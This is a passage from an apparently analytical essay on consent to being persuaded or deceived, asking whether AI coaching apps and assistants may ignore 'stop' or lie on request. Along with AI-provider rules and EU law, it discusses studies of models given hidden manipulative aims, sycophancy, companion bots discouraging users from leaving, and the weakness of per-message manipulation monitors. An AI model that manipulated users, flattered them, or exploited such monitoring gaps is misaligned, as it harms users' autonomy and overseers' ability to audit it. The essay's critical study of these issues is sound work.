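
### Why Sunday and Monday disagree

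Economists often explain such reversals by present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to the present. Suppose a run causes Ben 6 units of discomfort that day and brings him 8 units of benefit the next day, and he multiplies any discomfort or benefit after the current day by 0.6. On Sunday, the discomfort and the benefit are both in the future, so Monday's run is worth 0.6 × (8 − 6) = +1.2 and he wants to go. On Monday, the discomfort counts in full, so the run is worth −6 + 0.6 × 8 = −1.2 and he would rather stay at home, although he has learned nothing new about running.

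A penalty can get Ben to stick to his plan. If he loses something worth more than 1.2 as soon as he skips the run, running is the better option even on Monday. If the penalty arrives a day later, he will discount that too, so it has to be worth more than 2.

A penalty that is too small is worse than none. With a penalty of 1, Ben will skip the run and pay, which he values on Sunday as a loss of 0.6 with no benefit. People who only half understand themselves could easily make this mistake. If Ben thinks he multiplies the value of future outcomes by 0.7, he will expect the run to seem worth −0.4 on Monday and assume that a penalty of 0.5 is more than enough.

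Some of Monday's objections have nothing to do with present bias. If Ben has flu and the discomfort of the run would be 12, Sunday's Ben would not want him to go either, since 0.6 × (8 − 12) = −2.4. Unlike a flat ban on quitting, a penalty can allow for this. If the penalty is 3.2, the part of the benefit that Ben ignores on Monday, he will run whenever the discomfort is below 8 and stay at home whenever it is above 8, which is what he would have wanted on Sunday if he had known how he would feel.

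This explains why the two Bens disagree, but it doesn't prove that Sunday's Ben is right, since it is easy to favour running while resting.

### Nudging oneself

Instead of instructing an app, Ben could have rearranged his flat, for example by putting his running shoes in front of the door. Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, call this self-nudging, which means learning how nudges work and then using them on oneself. People who eat too much chocolate spread can keep it in the fridge, so they have to wait for it to soften. People who check their phones all day can leave them in another room.

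Critics of government nudges complain that officials may not know what people want, and that people may not notice what the officials are doing. Reijula and Hertwig think self-nudging largely avoids both problems. The self-nudger changes her own surroundings, knows what the change is for and how it works, and decides how hard it will be to undo. Behavioral Scientist's *Creating Citizen Choice Architects* also says there is little risk of paternalism when people nudge themselves.

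This seems right about the shoes. But if Ben locks away his games console on Sunday and wants it back on Monday, he is overruling himself, and we can ask again whether he knew best on Sunday or on Monday. Reijula and Hertwig don't claim that long-term plans should always take priority. They mention misers and people with anorexia, who suffer from too much self-control. They also take seriously George Ainslie's view that a person is a collection of competing desires that bargain with each other, none more fundamental than the rest. Still, they agree with the economist Thomas Schelling, who judged in 1985 that people need better rules for themselves more often than they risk binding themselves foolishly.

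With most self-nudges, it hardly matters who is right, because Monday's Ben can get his way with a minute's effort. But an app that ignores "stop" involves another party, which may have its own reasons for keeping him going.

### Putting money at stake

A commitment device goes further than most self-nudges because it restricts people's later options or attaches penalties to them. Two experiments with the Green Bank of Caraga, in the southern Philippines, tested how many people want such a device and what happens to those who accept one.

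*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) studied 2,000 smokers whom a bank's staff had approached on the street. The staff offered a savings account to 781 of them, chosen at random. Smokers who accepted paid in at least 50 pesos (about a dollar) and could add more, usually by handing it to a collector who visited every week. They couldn't withdraw any money for six months. The bank then tested their urine for traces of nicotine. Those who passed got their money back without interest, while those who failed or refused the test lost it to charity.

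Of the smokers who got the offer, nearly three-quarters said they wanted to quit at some point in their lives, but only 83 (11%) signed. Many people who want to change evidently don't want a penalty for failing.

A year after the offer, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test, with no deposits at stake. People who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, depending on how one counts those who missed the test. Since only about 9% to 15% of the control group passed, this is a large relative improvement. But an extra 3.4% of 781 people is about 27 people, and only 21 of those who signed passed the test. So either the offer also helped some people who turned it down, or the true effect is smaller than the estimate. (Two of the three researchers had ties to stickK, a company that offers commitment contracts online.)

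Of the 83 people who signed the contract, 54 failed at six months. Only seven of these passed the later surprise test, compared with 14 of the 29 who had passed the first test, so losing the money doesn't seem to have taught many people to quit. But those who failed had also risked less, with an average of 277 pesos in their accounts, compared with 1,080 for those who passed. By the halfway point, only about one in ten of those who went on to fail was still making deposits. The contract therefore gave people some say later on, since they couldn't recover their old deposits but could refuse to risk any more.

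One woman who passed at six months worked in a bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes. She told an interviewer that the fear of losing her savings had helped her refuse. She stayed off cigarettes for a year, relapsed soon after, and wasn't sure whether she would sign up again.

The other experiment, reported in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006), restricted withdrawals without threatening to confiscate people's money. The account paid ordinary interest, but clients couldn't withdraw until a date, or a savings total, that they had chosen. The bank made exceptions for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moves out of the area, but it asked for documents. It offered the account to 710 existing clients, and 202 (28%) opened one.

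After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos more in the group assigned to get the offer than in a group the bank had left alone. This was about four-fifths of what clients had typically held at the start. The average gain over a third group, which had received a visit encouraging them to save but no new account, was 288 pesos, which could easily be due to chance. However, the offer made clients about six percentage points more likely than the third group to increase their savings at all, a statistically significant difference.

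Failure was less dramatic here. About half of the clients paid in nothing after their opening deposit. Of the 62 who had chosen a target amount, only six had reached it after a year, so the others still couldn't withdraw their money. Ashraf and colleagues point out that they could have cheated by borrowing the difference from a friend for five minutes. When 110 of the accounts with a target date matured, the owners of 109 left the money where it was, which suggests they didn't resent the lock.

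A weaker device did more harm in another Philippine experiment, described in Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails*. Of the people who could open an account with regular instalments, 27% did. They chose their own penalties for missing payments, but 55% of them defaulted. *When Commitment Fails* suggests that the penalties were too small and that the people who chose them only partly understood their own lack of self-control. Ben makes the same mistake if he sets his penalty at 0.5.

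### Asking others not to listen

The contract made smoking expensive but left the smokers free to do it, whereas Odysseus, in Homer's story, asked his crew to restrain him. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths, so he told the crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and leave him there no matter what he said. Such an instruction is called a self-binding agreement, or Ulysses contract, after his Latin name.

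Some people with severe mental illness want similar agreements with their doctors. Suppose Iris has bipolar disorder. During manic episodes she hardly sleeps, gives away her savings, and is certain she has never been better. While she is well, she asks her doctors to admit her to hospital the next time these signs appear, even if she refuses.

The case for following her earlier instruction is that she knows from experience how her episodes end, whereas the certainty she feels during one is a symptom. When the episode is over, she will still have the debts and will probably agree again with what she signed. Doctors who obey her refusal put a state of mind that lasts a few weeks ahead of the one she has for most of her life.

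On the other hand, the later Iris has to stay on a locked ward. She may be manic and still be right that a particular drug makes her ill. Her doctors may also mistake ordinary high spirits for a warning sign, and the agreement gives them a reason to discount her when she says so. These are good reasons to describe the warning signs precisely and to have someone independent confirm them, but they don't seem strong enough to rule out such agreements.

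Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, discusses two rules for choosing between a person's conflicting decisions. Feinberg would follow the most voluntary decision, and perhaps the earlier one if two are equally voluntary. Gerald Dworkin would follow an earlier consent if it explicitly ruled out later dissent. Both rules support Iris's agreement, but Chwang doubts that they always give the right answer. While his mind is clear, a man might ask for euthanasia if he ever becomes mildly senile. If he then becomes senile and wants to go on living, it is hard to believe that anyone may kill him because he foresaw this.

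The later decision can also be better informed. Reijula and Hertwig cite Schelling's example of pregnant women who ask hospital staff not to have nitrous oxide, a painkilling gas, available in the delivery room. A woman who begs for the gas during her first labour does so because she now knows how much labour hurts, not because she is ill or bewitched. She could only guess at the pain when she made the request. If she had already had three children, her earlier decision would deserve more weight.

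Ben is closer to the woman in labour than to Iris. He is tired on Monday, but he can make decisions perfectly well, and he knows more about the rain than he did on Sunday. He has run before, so he probably knew roughly how he would feel, which gives his earlier request some weight. But missing one run is far less serious than being shipwrecked, and it doesn't justify ignoring his objection.

### The Russian nobleman

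Sometimes neither self is impaired. Parfit imagined a young socialist nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but worries that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

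His wife has a reason to refuse, because she made her promise to the young man. If his ideals were essential to him, only he could release her from the promise, and he no longer exists.

But this argument also supports the older man's side. If he is a different person, the young man was giving away somebody else's inheritance, and if he is the same person, it is unclear why he can't change his mind. He may have become greedy, or he may have thought for twenty years about what would help the peasants and reached a different conclusion.

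Now suppose the politics are reversed. A young reactionary, afraid his views will soften, makes his wife promise never to let him give his land away. In middle age he is ashamed of how the peasants live and begs her to release him from the promise. If she ought to, our sympathy for the young socialist probably comes more from concern for the peasants than from a belief that earlier selves have special authority.

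Ben gives his two instructions only one night apart, so nobody would say that he has become someone else. The nobleman's problem would arise if Ben asked an AI system to keep him a vegetarian for the next thirty years, whatever he came to think, because the system would then be working against his considered opinions and not just a lapse on one evening.

### Approval afterwards

The app might ignore "stop" on the chance that Ben will be pleased about it on Tuesday. Um holds that nobody can consent to something that has already happened, but Chwang defends what he calls subsequent consent. He thinks consenting to an act is essentially not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and that people can take this attitude after the act as well as before. Chwang did so himself when a graduate student cited a draft of his paper before asking permission.

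A person can be glad that someone did something and still mind that they did it. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and you then learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You can be glad that he threw it and still demand that he pay for your ruined belongings. Similarly, Ben may be glad that he went running and still object that the app ignored him. A message on Tuesday asking whether he enjoyed his run would therefore not show whether he minds having been ignored.

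The app also has to act before anyone knows what Ben will think. Chwang replies that people who rely on prior consent can be mistaken too, for example if someone has deceived a surgeon about what the patient agreed to. In both cases, he says, we can ask whether the person who acted had good reason to expect consent. His best example comes from Mill: an officer seizes a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, because there is no time to warn him. The officer can be almost certain that the man won't mind, whereas the app has much less reason to expect that of Ben and has plenty of time to ask him.

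A more serious problem is that successful influence may also make the person approve of it. If the app spends a year convincing Ben that he can't trust his own judgement, he may sincerely thank it for ignoring him. Chwang accepts that approval doesn't count if it comes from brainwashing, because brainwashing bypasses a person's rational faculties. He also thinks an opinion from before the brainwashing should count for more than one from after it. But he admits that he can't fully explain which causes of approval are acceptable. Parents also instil the values by which their children later judge their upbringing, and this is usually fine.

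It matters why Ben approves of the coaching. If he has come to like running because he sleeps better and no longer gets out of breath on the stairs, he has good evidence that the coaching helped him. If he approves because the app keeps telling him how grateful he will be, his approval is another effect of the influence he is supposed to be judging.

Companies also tend to hear from the users who stayed, who are less likely to object. Suppose an app ignores 100 users who say "stop". Forty of them are angry and delete it, and 54 of the remaining 60 later say they don't mind. The company can truthfully report that 90% of the ignored users who stayed don't mind, although only 54% of all the users it ignored said so.

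Even genuine approval has limits. Chwang agrees that in sexual matters a refusal at the time outweighs consent given earlier, and probably consent given later too. He contrasts this with an agreement to sell a record collection for $50, where a change of heart deserves less protection. Coaching falls between the two, and some parts are more personal than others.

### Coaching that people choose

In 1999, Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander proposed a golden rule for persuasive technology, that designers should never try to persuade people of anything the designers themselves would not consent to be persuaded of. They also asked designers to disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, except where disclosure would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal.

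The golden rule forbids a lot of bad design, but it is little help when Ben objects on Monday evening. The app's designers may all be keen runners who would happily let an app push them to run in the rain, but their preferences don't resolve Ben's objection that he doesn't want this now. The exception to disclosure is also too broad for an app like his, because nudges often still work when disclosed.

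Services that people choose can meet a higher standard. Reijula and Hertwig describe customers who signed up for a weekly box of organic food because they were tired of impulse buying at the supermarket. A company packs the box, but the customers chose the purpose and know how the arrangement works. If they later crave something else, they are free to buy it.

An AI coach is more complicated than a box of vegetables because it can respond to the objection. When Ben types "stop", it can ask whether he is ill and suggest a ten-minute walk instead. It can also argue with him, and language models are good at arguing. If the coach is free to decide whether he really means it, it is judging an objection to itself, and it could always find some reason to think that what he wanted on Sunday is what he really wants.

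Measuring only how much people exercise would not settle whether a coach should persist after they object, because ignoring their objections might well get more of them to exercise. Researchers could instead randomly assign people to a coach that stops at once or one that tries once more. Some weeks later, they could ask everyone, including those who had deleted the app, whether they minded. Ideally, someone other than the coach would ask.

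### What "stop" should do

If Ben can waive his right against manipulation but can't permanently give it up, then "do not let me quit" can't mean that he has lost the power to quit. It is more sensibly read as a request to make quitting harder than usual. The app can make quitting harder by charging him a penalty he has chosen, but it shouldn't keep pressing him after he has told it to stop.

The difference between the penalty and the pressure resembles Chwang's contrast between the record collection and sex. Losing a deposit is an ordinary consequence of an agreement, and Ben can accept it without anyone doing anything further to him. A message meant to shame him acts on his feelings while he is refusing it. So when Ben says "stop", the messages should end immediately, and he shouldn't have to give a reason, even if he still loses the money.

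He could agree in advance to one exception, which lets the app reply once with a note he wrote on Sunday, such as "You always feel better afterwards." The note would remind him of his own reason and take five seconds to read. A second reply would turn his request into a negotiation, and the app would probably be better at negotiating than he is.

"Stop" is also ambiguous. Ben may mean this message, tonight's run or the whole arrangement, and he shouldn't have to work out which while he is annoyed. The app can stop messaging him for the evening and ask the next day, in neutral words, whether he wants to continue. If he doesn't answer, it should not message him again.

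A delay is easier to defend for the penalty. Suppose Ben agrees on Sunday that he can cancel the penalty whenever he likes, but that cancelling takes effect the next day. If he cancels on Monday evening, he still has to pay for missing that night's run, so not wanting to go out gives him no reason to cancel. The discomfort and the benefit of Tuesday's run are both still in the future, and the run is worth +1.2 to him. If he cancels anyway, present bias isn't the explanation, and the app has no reason to favor the opinion he held on Sunday.

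A delay of one night is enough for this purpose. A month's delay would hold Ben to runs he had already rejected with a clear head. Ben must also have chosen the delay himself, rather than the company setting it by default, and the app shouldn't use the time to change his mind. The delay needs an exception for illness and injury, as the locked savings accounts had. The bank asked for a hospital bill, but the app can take Ben's word because only a few pounds are at stake. The delay should apply only to the penalty, not to cancelling his subscription.

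Chloe has less reason to accept a delay. If, the day before her job offer expires, she tells her assistant to stop lying to her, another day of possible lies would not correct for present bias. The assistant should stop immediately and tell her which of its earlier reports were false, unless she would rather not know.

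## Can an AI system and its provider be trusted with permission to influence?

When Chloe tells her assistant to stop lying about her project, she relies on the company to have built it to stop when asked. A doctor who kept deceiving a patient after she had asked for the truth could lose his licence, and a researcher would have to answer to a review board. An AI system has no licence to lose, so Chloe depends mostly on the company's rules and, beyond those, on the law.

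Two companies are often involved. Ben's coaching app might come from a fitness company that rents its language model from a larger firm such as OpenAI. Either company could have its own reasons for influencing him.

### A secret aim

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an AI adviser has an aim that the user doesn't know about. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conversations, the researchers had given the model a secret aim. Some aims were harmful, such as making the user dependent on AI, collecting personal details or promoting paid products. Others were benign, such as pointing out cheaper options.

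People rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average rating rose by 3.3 points, but individual changes varied widely, and the typical person's rating hardly changed. This average combines honest conversations with conversations steered in opposite directions, so it doesn't measure how well secret aims work. A 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues, which Shen and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence. People who talked to an AI with a hidden manipulative objective moved towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. The hidden objective alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological tactics.

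If that result holds up, the model can generate manipulative messages when the company has only given it a goal. This is a problem for Ben, who wanted to tick the tactics he accepts. He might find each message acceptable on its own while the app steadily moves him towards the premium plan.

The study also had protections that users of commercial apps don't usually get. A review board approved it, and the researchers avoided dangerous topics. Participants consented to the procedures, and the researchers told them the model's secret aim afterwards. A shopping app could use the same model with the same aim without any of these protections.

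### Influence that pays

Doctors can have conflicts of interest too, but the company coaching Ben has an especially awkward one, because it may earn more if he doesn't quite succeed. Suppose it charges £10 a month. It earns £30 if the coaching works so well that Ben becomes a regular runner after three months and cancels, but £120 if he spends a year nearly succeeding. If the company selects whichever messages go with the longest subscriptions, it may end up with ones that keep him hopeful and dependent, even if nobody there wants him to fail.

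Charging Ben only when he reaches a goal would remove this incentive, but it would give the company a reason to push him too hard or suggest easy goals. No way of charging removes the conflict entirely, so he should at least know how the app makes money and what its designers measure.

Flattery is a related problem. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists as a known risk of chatbots that they affirm false beliefs to remain agreeable. Users may reward them for it. In the conspiracy experiments, people rated the AI as more collaborative when it supported their suspicions. A company that trains its model on such ratings could unintentionally teach it to flatter.

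Chloe would find this particularly hard to detect, because she has asked for false good news. Suppose she has permitted one lie in 20 reports, and the model's tendency to please people adds two more. If the false reports fall at random, she thinks each report is 95% likely to be true when the real figure is 85%. Each report then gives her 0.39 bits of information instead of the 0.71 she expects, a loss of almost half. When she discovers the extra errors, the company can attribute them to her request.

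Greg's request gives his provider a similar excuse. He asked for a companion with feelings, so when he says goodnight and Nina replies that she will be lonely, her reply fits the story. It also keeps him talking, which may be good for business. One harmful aim in the study by Shen and colleagues was to encourage this sort of reliance, for example by having a chatbot tell a lonely user it can be the one place she comes to.

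One goodbye isn't enough to tell whether Nina's sadness is part of the story or part of the company's sales technique, but a hundred might be. A well-written character would sometimes be sleepy herself, or pleased that Greg was meeting a friend. If Nina is sad only when he tries to leave, the company has probably shaped her for its own purposes, and Greg didn't consent to that by asking for a story.

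Milder versions appear in ordinary chatbots. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". A phrase like that is trivial, but it makes people want the next message whether or not they need it.

### What the app knows about Ben

The evidence is mixed on whether an AI's knowledge of its users makes it hard to resist, as many people worry. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict how far each participant's belief would move, using the transcript and the initial rating. The best predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual changes and accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Adding participants' demographic details and personality scores made little difference for three of the models and raised the fourth's correlation from 0.38 to 0.42.

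The studies that Shen and colleagues review also disagree about producing a change, which is different from predicting one. Some found that tailoring a message to someone's psychology made it more persuasive, while others found mixed gains over a good generic message.

Ben's app has better information than a personality questionnaire, though. It has a record of which messages have got him out of the house before, and at what time of day. It could find by trial and error that he responds to praise at nine o'clock, without any theory of why. An experiment with a single conversation can't test this kind of learning, and Shen and colleagues say that real manipulation may build up over many sessions as the system's memory grows.

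### One permission, many messages

A patient who asks her doctor to lie about a bad prognosis is probably thinking of one conversation, or a few. If Ben's app sends him five messages a day, his one sentence of permission covers 1,825 messages in a year. If each has a one in a thousand chance of going further than he would have accepted, the chance that he gets at least one such message is 1 − 0.999¹⁸²⁵, or about 84%. An error rate that would be excellent for a human coach who sees him once a week is therefore too high for the app.

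Ben will also change during the year. Xu and colleagues criticize rules that sort users into vulnerable and ordinary groups only once, when they register, because someone may become vulnerable later, after a diagnosis, a divorce or the loss of a job. Their argument is about protective rules, but it applies equally to permissions. Ben might have laughed at a joke about his stomach when he signed up. Two months later, just after his girlfriend has left him, the same joke could hurt him badly even though his settings are the same.

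Xu and colleagues recommend responding to a person's current situation without labeling them permanently. For Ben, that would mean softening the messages when he seems distressed and checking whether he still wants them. However, an app can only notice his distress by tracking his mood, and it could use the same information to choose when he is easiest to push. He should be able to let the app use his mood to protect him while forbidding it from using his mood to pressure him.

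### Nobody to debrief

On the last day of Dev's study, someone is responsible for telling him how the researchers misled him. A subscription continues until the customer leaves, and by then the company has little reason to tell the customer anything.

A company could easily automate the job. Chloe's assistant could record each false report as it made it and give her the list whenever she asked. It would have to keep this record outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, explains that a ChatGPT conversation may grow too long for the model to process. The system then drops part of it, usually keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what the model can still see. The assistant might then be unable to tell which of last month's reports were false. It might even have lost the message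 in which Chloe limited the lies to encouraging ones about her progress.

### Watching an AI more closely than a person

In some ways, an AI should be easier to trust than a human persuader. Nobody records what a personal trainer says to a client in the gym. The company behind Ben's app can keep every message the app sends, review the conversation from the evening he typed "Stop", and test a new version on thousands of simulated users before he uses it.

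It can also impose limits that a person would struggle to keep. OpenAI wants assistants that act on a user's behalf to work within an agreed scope, and suggests recording that scope in a structured form that a platform can enforce and audit. The form might list the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. The tactics Ben ticked could go into a similar record, and separate software could check each message against it. A trainer who has promised not to mention Ben's weight may do so anyway on a bad day. The software's checks wouldn't depend on mood, though they could still miss a subtle insult.

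This is a good reason to think an AI could be fit to hold permission to influence people. It doesn't show that any particular system is fit, because someone has to do the checking and know what to look for. Shen and colleagues applied four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to their 1,035 conversations. Only one of the scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, was related to how much people's beliefs changed, and the correlation was weak (0.14).

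The detectors may still recognize manipulative tactics, as their designers intended, and Ben may object to a guilt trip even if it fails. But a company that counted few manipulative phrases in its logs would learn very little about how strongly it was influencing people.

Checking messages one at a time can also miss the harm in these relationships, which Xu and colleagues argue usually comes from a sequence of exchanges in which each reply is warm and appropriate on its own. If the app spends months teaching Ben to distrust his own judgement, an auditor who reads any one message may see only a coach advising caution. To detect this, the auditor would have to follow Ben over time.

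Tests have also found that models don't always follow their companies' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit of 16 models from six companies, in which a language model judged whether each answer followed a published rule. In the main comparison, each company's own model was the judge. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% against Anthropic's rules, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% against OpenAI's, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, and OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026. A judge from the same company may also share the blind spots of the model it judges.

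OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that the company's newer models comply better with its rules, but acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from measuring older models against newer rules. It describes the rules as a target and doesn't claim that the models already meet them.

The most important difference from a review board is independence. A board doesn't work for the researcher whose study it reviews, whereas the company usually holds the logs, chooses the tests and decides what to publish. Outside auditors could do this work, but they would have to read some very private conversations and would need separate permission from users, perhaps from a sample of volunteers.

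### Who can give the permission

Ben's claim against manipulation and Chloe's claim against deception are theirs alone to waive. Suppose Chloe's employer pays for her assistant and, afraid that she will resign, tells it to exaggerate her progress. The employer may decide which tools she uses at work, but it can't waive her claim, so the lies wrong her just as they would if nobody had given permission.

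The employer could ask Chloe to agree, but her agreement might not be voluntary if she would lose the job by refusing. Chloe's permission also does not allow the assistant to mislead an employer who relies on its reports.

An AI system often can't tell who is asking. OpenAI gives the example of a 41-year-old father of two who plans to vote for one candidate and asks ChatGPT to change his mind. OpenAI wants the model to give him general arguments for the other side and information about his interests, but not persuasion tailored to him. If the model did tailor its persuasion, anybody could get around the ban on targeted political persuasion by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

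If the voter is who he claims to be, this is a serious loss for him, because he has asked for something that a well-informed friend could legitimately give him. OpenAI refuses because it can't tell his request from an impostor's. The same problem would arise if someone else set up the coaching app on Ben's phone and typed "use whatever works". A company could reduce the risk by asking the person receiving the messages to confirm the permission, especially before allowing any lies.

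### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, followed by those of developers (the businesses that build on its models) and then those of users. Many of the rules are defaults that a developer or user can change. The following table uses the October 2025 text.

| Behaviour | Can a user switch it on? | Can a developer? |
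|---|---|---|
| Arguing for one side | Yes | Yes |
| Insulting the user | Yes, explicitly | Yes, explicitly |
| Lying to the user | Yes, explicitly | Yes, explicitly |
| Political persuasion tailored to an individual | No | No |
| A relationship that undermines the user's human ones | No | No |
| Pursuing revenue for OpenAI | No | No |

Ana's request is easy to handle. When a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change his mind, OpenAI wants the model to argue for taxes and treats a polite refusal as a mistake, because most persuasion is permitted on request. By default, the model must also not mislead Ana by omitting facts that would materially change her understanding, which is close to what she ought to ask for anyway. But if her theory is about a stolen election, the rule on political persuasion may prevent the model from using what it knows about her.

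Whether OpenAI's rules permit Ben's "whatever works" is less clear. OpenAI forbids the assistant to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by psychological manipulation, but getting Ben to run is Ben's agenda. OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, without explaining whether this covers manipulation that the target has requested.

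The rules for particular tactics are clearer. OpenAI lets users ask the model to insult them, and gives the example of a balding professor who wants to be roasted. So Ben could probably have the app shame him about his body if he specifically asked. Only an explicit instruction can override the rule against lying, and "whatever works" doesn't mention lies, so the app shouldn't falsely tell him that his friends have been out running.

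Chloe's explicit request for false encouragement seems to be allowed. Without such a request, the model mustn't tell even white lies. In OpenAI's example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, and the model may not assure him that she will just to make him less anxious. OpenAI explains that requiring explicit instructions for such exceptions keeps them transparent. The exception is transparent to Chloe on the day she gives the instruction, but when she reads on Thursday that her prototype has passed its tests, that doesn't help her tell whether the report is true.

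The rule on lying sets no maximum stakes for a permitted lie, and it doesn't require an expiry date for the permission or a list of the falsehoods at the end. If Chloe tells the assistant to stop lying, her newer instruction replaces the older one. But if she only asks whether Thursday's report was true, the assistant has to infer whether she is withdrawing her permission or testing it.

An existing OpenAI rule would help. An assistant carrying out a task on its own may deceive people only with explicit authorization. Every agreed scope must also have a time limit, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new scope. OpenAI wrote this rule for jobs such as booking travel, but if it applied to Chloe, the lies would end after perhaps a month unless she renewed her permission.

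### When the developer gives the order

OpenAI ranks developers above users and lets developers override the rule against lying. This fits badly with the principle that only the person influenced can give permission. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company has built a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want its customers to know. When a customer asks, Fred should reply that it isn't sure, even though the customer hasn't agreed to be lied to.

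In a more direct example of hidden influence, a company tells its customer service bot to use empathetic language when it refuses refunds, and to keep this instruction secret. The bot may tell customers that it can't authorize refunds, but not why it sounds so sympathetic. This influence is mild, and human staff get similar training, but the company is still managing customers' feelings with a technique it has chosen to hide from them.

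OpenAI warns developers that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies. It also defends giving developers broad latitude, arguing that those who restrict users too much will be less competitive. Competition may well discourage excessive restrictions, but it does much less to discourage deception that customers never discover.

The ban on pursuing revenue is limited too, since it covers only revenue for OpenAI and other companies that provide language models. If a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, the model should tell him that the free plan may be enough. But OpenAI gives the example of a shop whose assistant steers customers towards the shop's own products, and doesn't object to this. The company behind Ben's fitness app could presumably tell it to promote the premium plan, even though his permission covers only coaching.

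These rules don't cover everything that matters to Ben. OpenAI points out that they describe the model and not the whole product. The fitness company decides when notifications arrive and how many screens Ben has to click through to cancel.

The rules also change. OpenAI announced four updates between September 2025 and August 2026. One, in October 2025, added a rule against the assistant undermining users' relationships with other people. That change protects Greg, but a later one could loosen a limit he relies on. If a company changes what a permission allows, it should ask for the permission again.

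### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a comparable document that it calls a constitution. The version it released in January 2026 is stricter about honesty. It says Claude should basically never lie to the people it talks to or actively deceive them, including with white lies. Arguing a side at a user's request and playing a role the user has set up don't count as lying, because neither involves sincere assertion. Claude also shouldn't influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. It may appeal to emotions only where the appeal is accurate and relevant.

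Claude can give Ana her argument on these terms, and Farah her practice interview. It can give Ben blunt feedback and, if it's true, remind him that he usually regrets skipping a run. It probably can't give him a guilt trip out of proportion to one missed run, even though he asked for it. In effect, Anthropic doesn't let him waive part of his right against manipulation when he uses Claude.

Chloe would probably get a refusal. She wants to believe the false reports, so they have to look like sincere assertions. She could reply that she has set up a game, like the players of Liar, Liar, and that nothing said in a game is sincere. But unlike those players, she will use what she is told to decide what to do about her project.

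A company may reasonably decline to lie to customers who ask it to, just as a doctor may decline to deceive a willing patient. Chloe's consent would remove her complaint against the assistant without entitling her to its help.

### European law

Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024), less depends on what the user wanted. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban covers both intended and unintended distortion. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

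The article has no exception for people who consent. According to recital 29, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, the ban shouldn't affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation, that follows the applicable law and medical standards. The recital gives the explicit consent of the patient or a legal representative as an example of those standards, so consent helps there as part of properly regulated medicine. A therapist's patient may benefit from this, but Ben's coaching app isn't medical treatment merely because running is healthy. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the prohibited practices aren't binding, so they couldn't add a general exception for consent either.

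In practice, the requirement of significant harm means that most requests are allowed. Ana's model gives her arguments and evidence, which should help her decide. Ben's guilt trips may be purposefully manipulative, but an extra run in the rain is hardly a significant harm. If the app shamed him into running on an injured knee until he needed surgery, the company could be in trouble, and "he told us to use whatever works" would not be a complete defense.

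Chloe's arrangement is the most open to legal challenge of the three. The reports are purposefully deceptive, and losing a good job because of one might well count as significant harm. Her provider could argue that she could still make an informed decision because she knew that some of the good news would be false. A court might give this some weight, but she had to decide about the job on Friday, and the assistant was hiding the one fact she needed.
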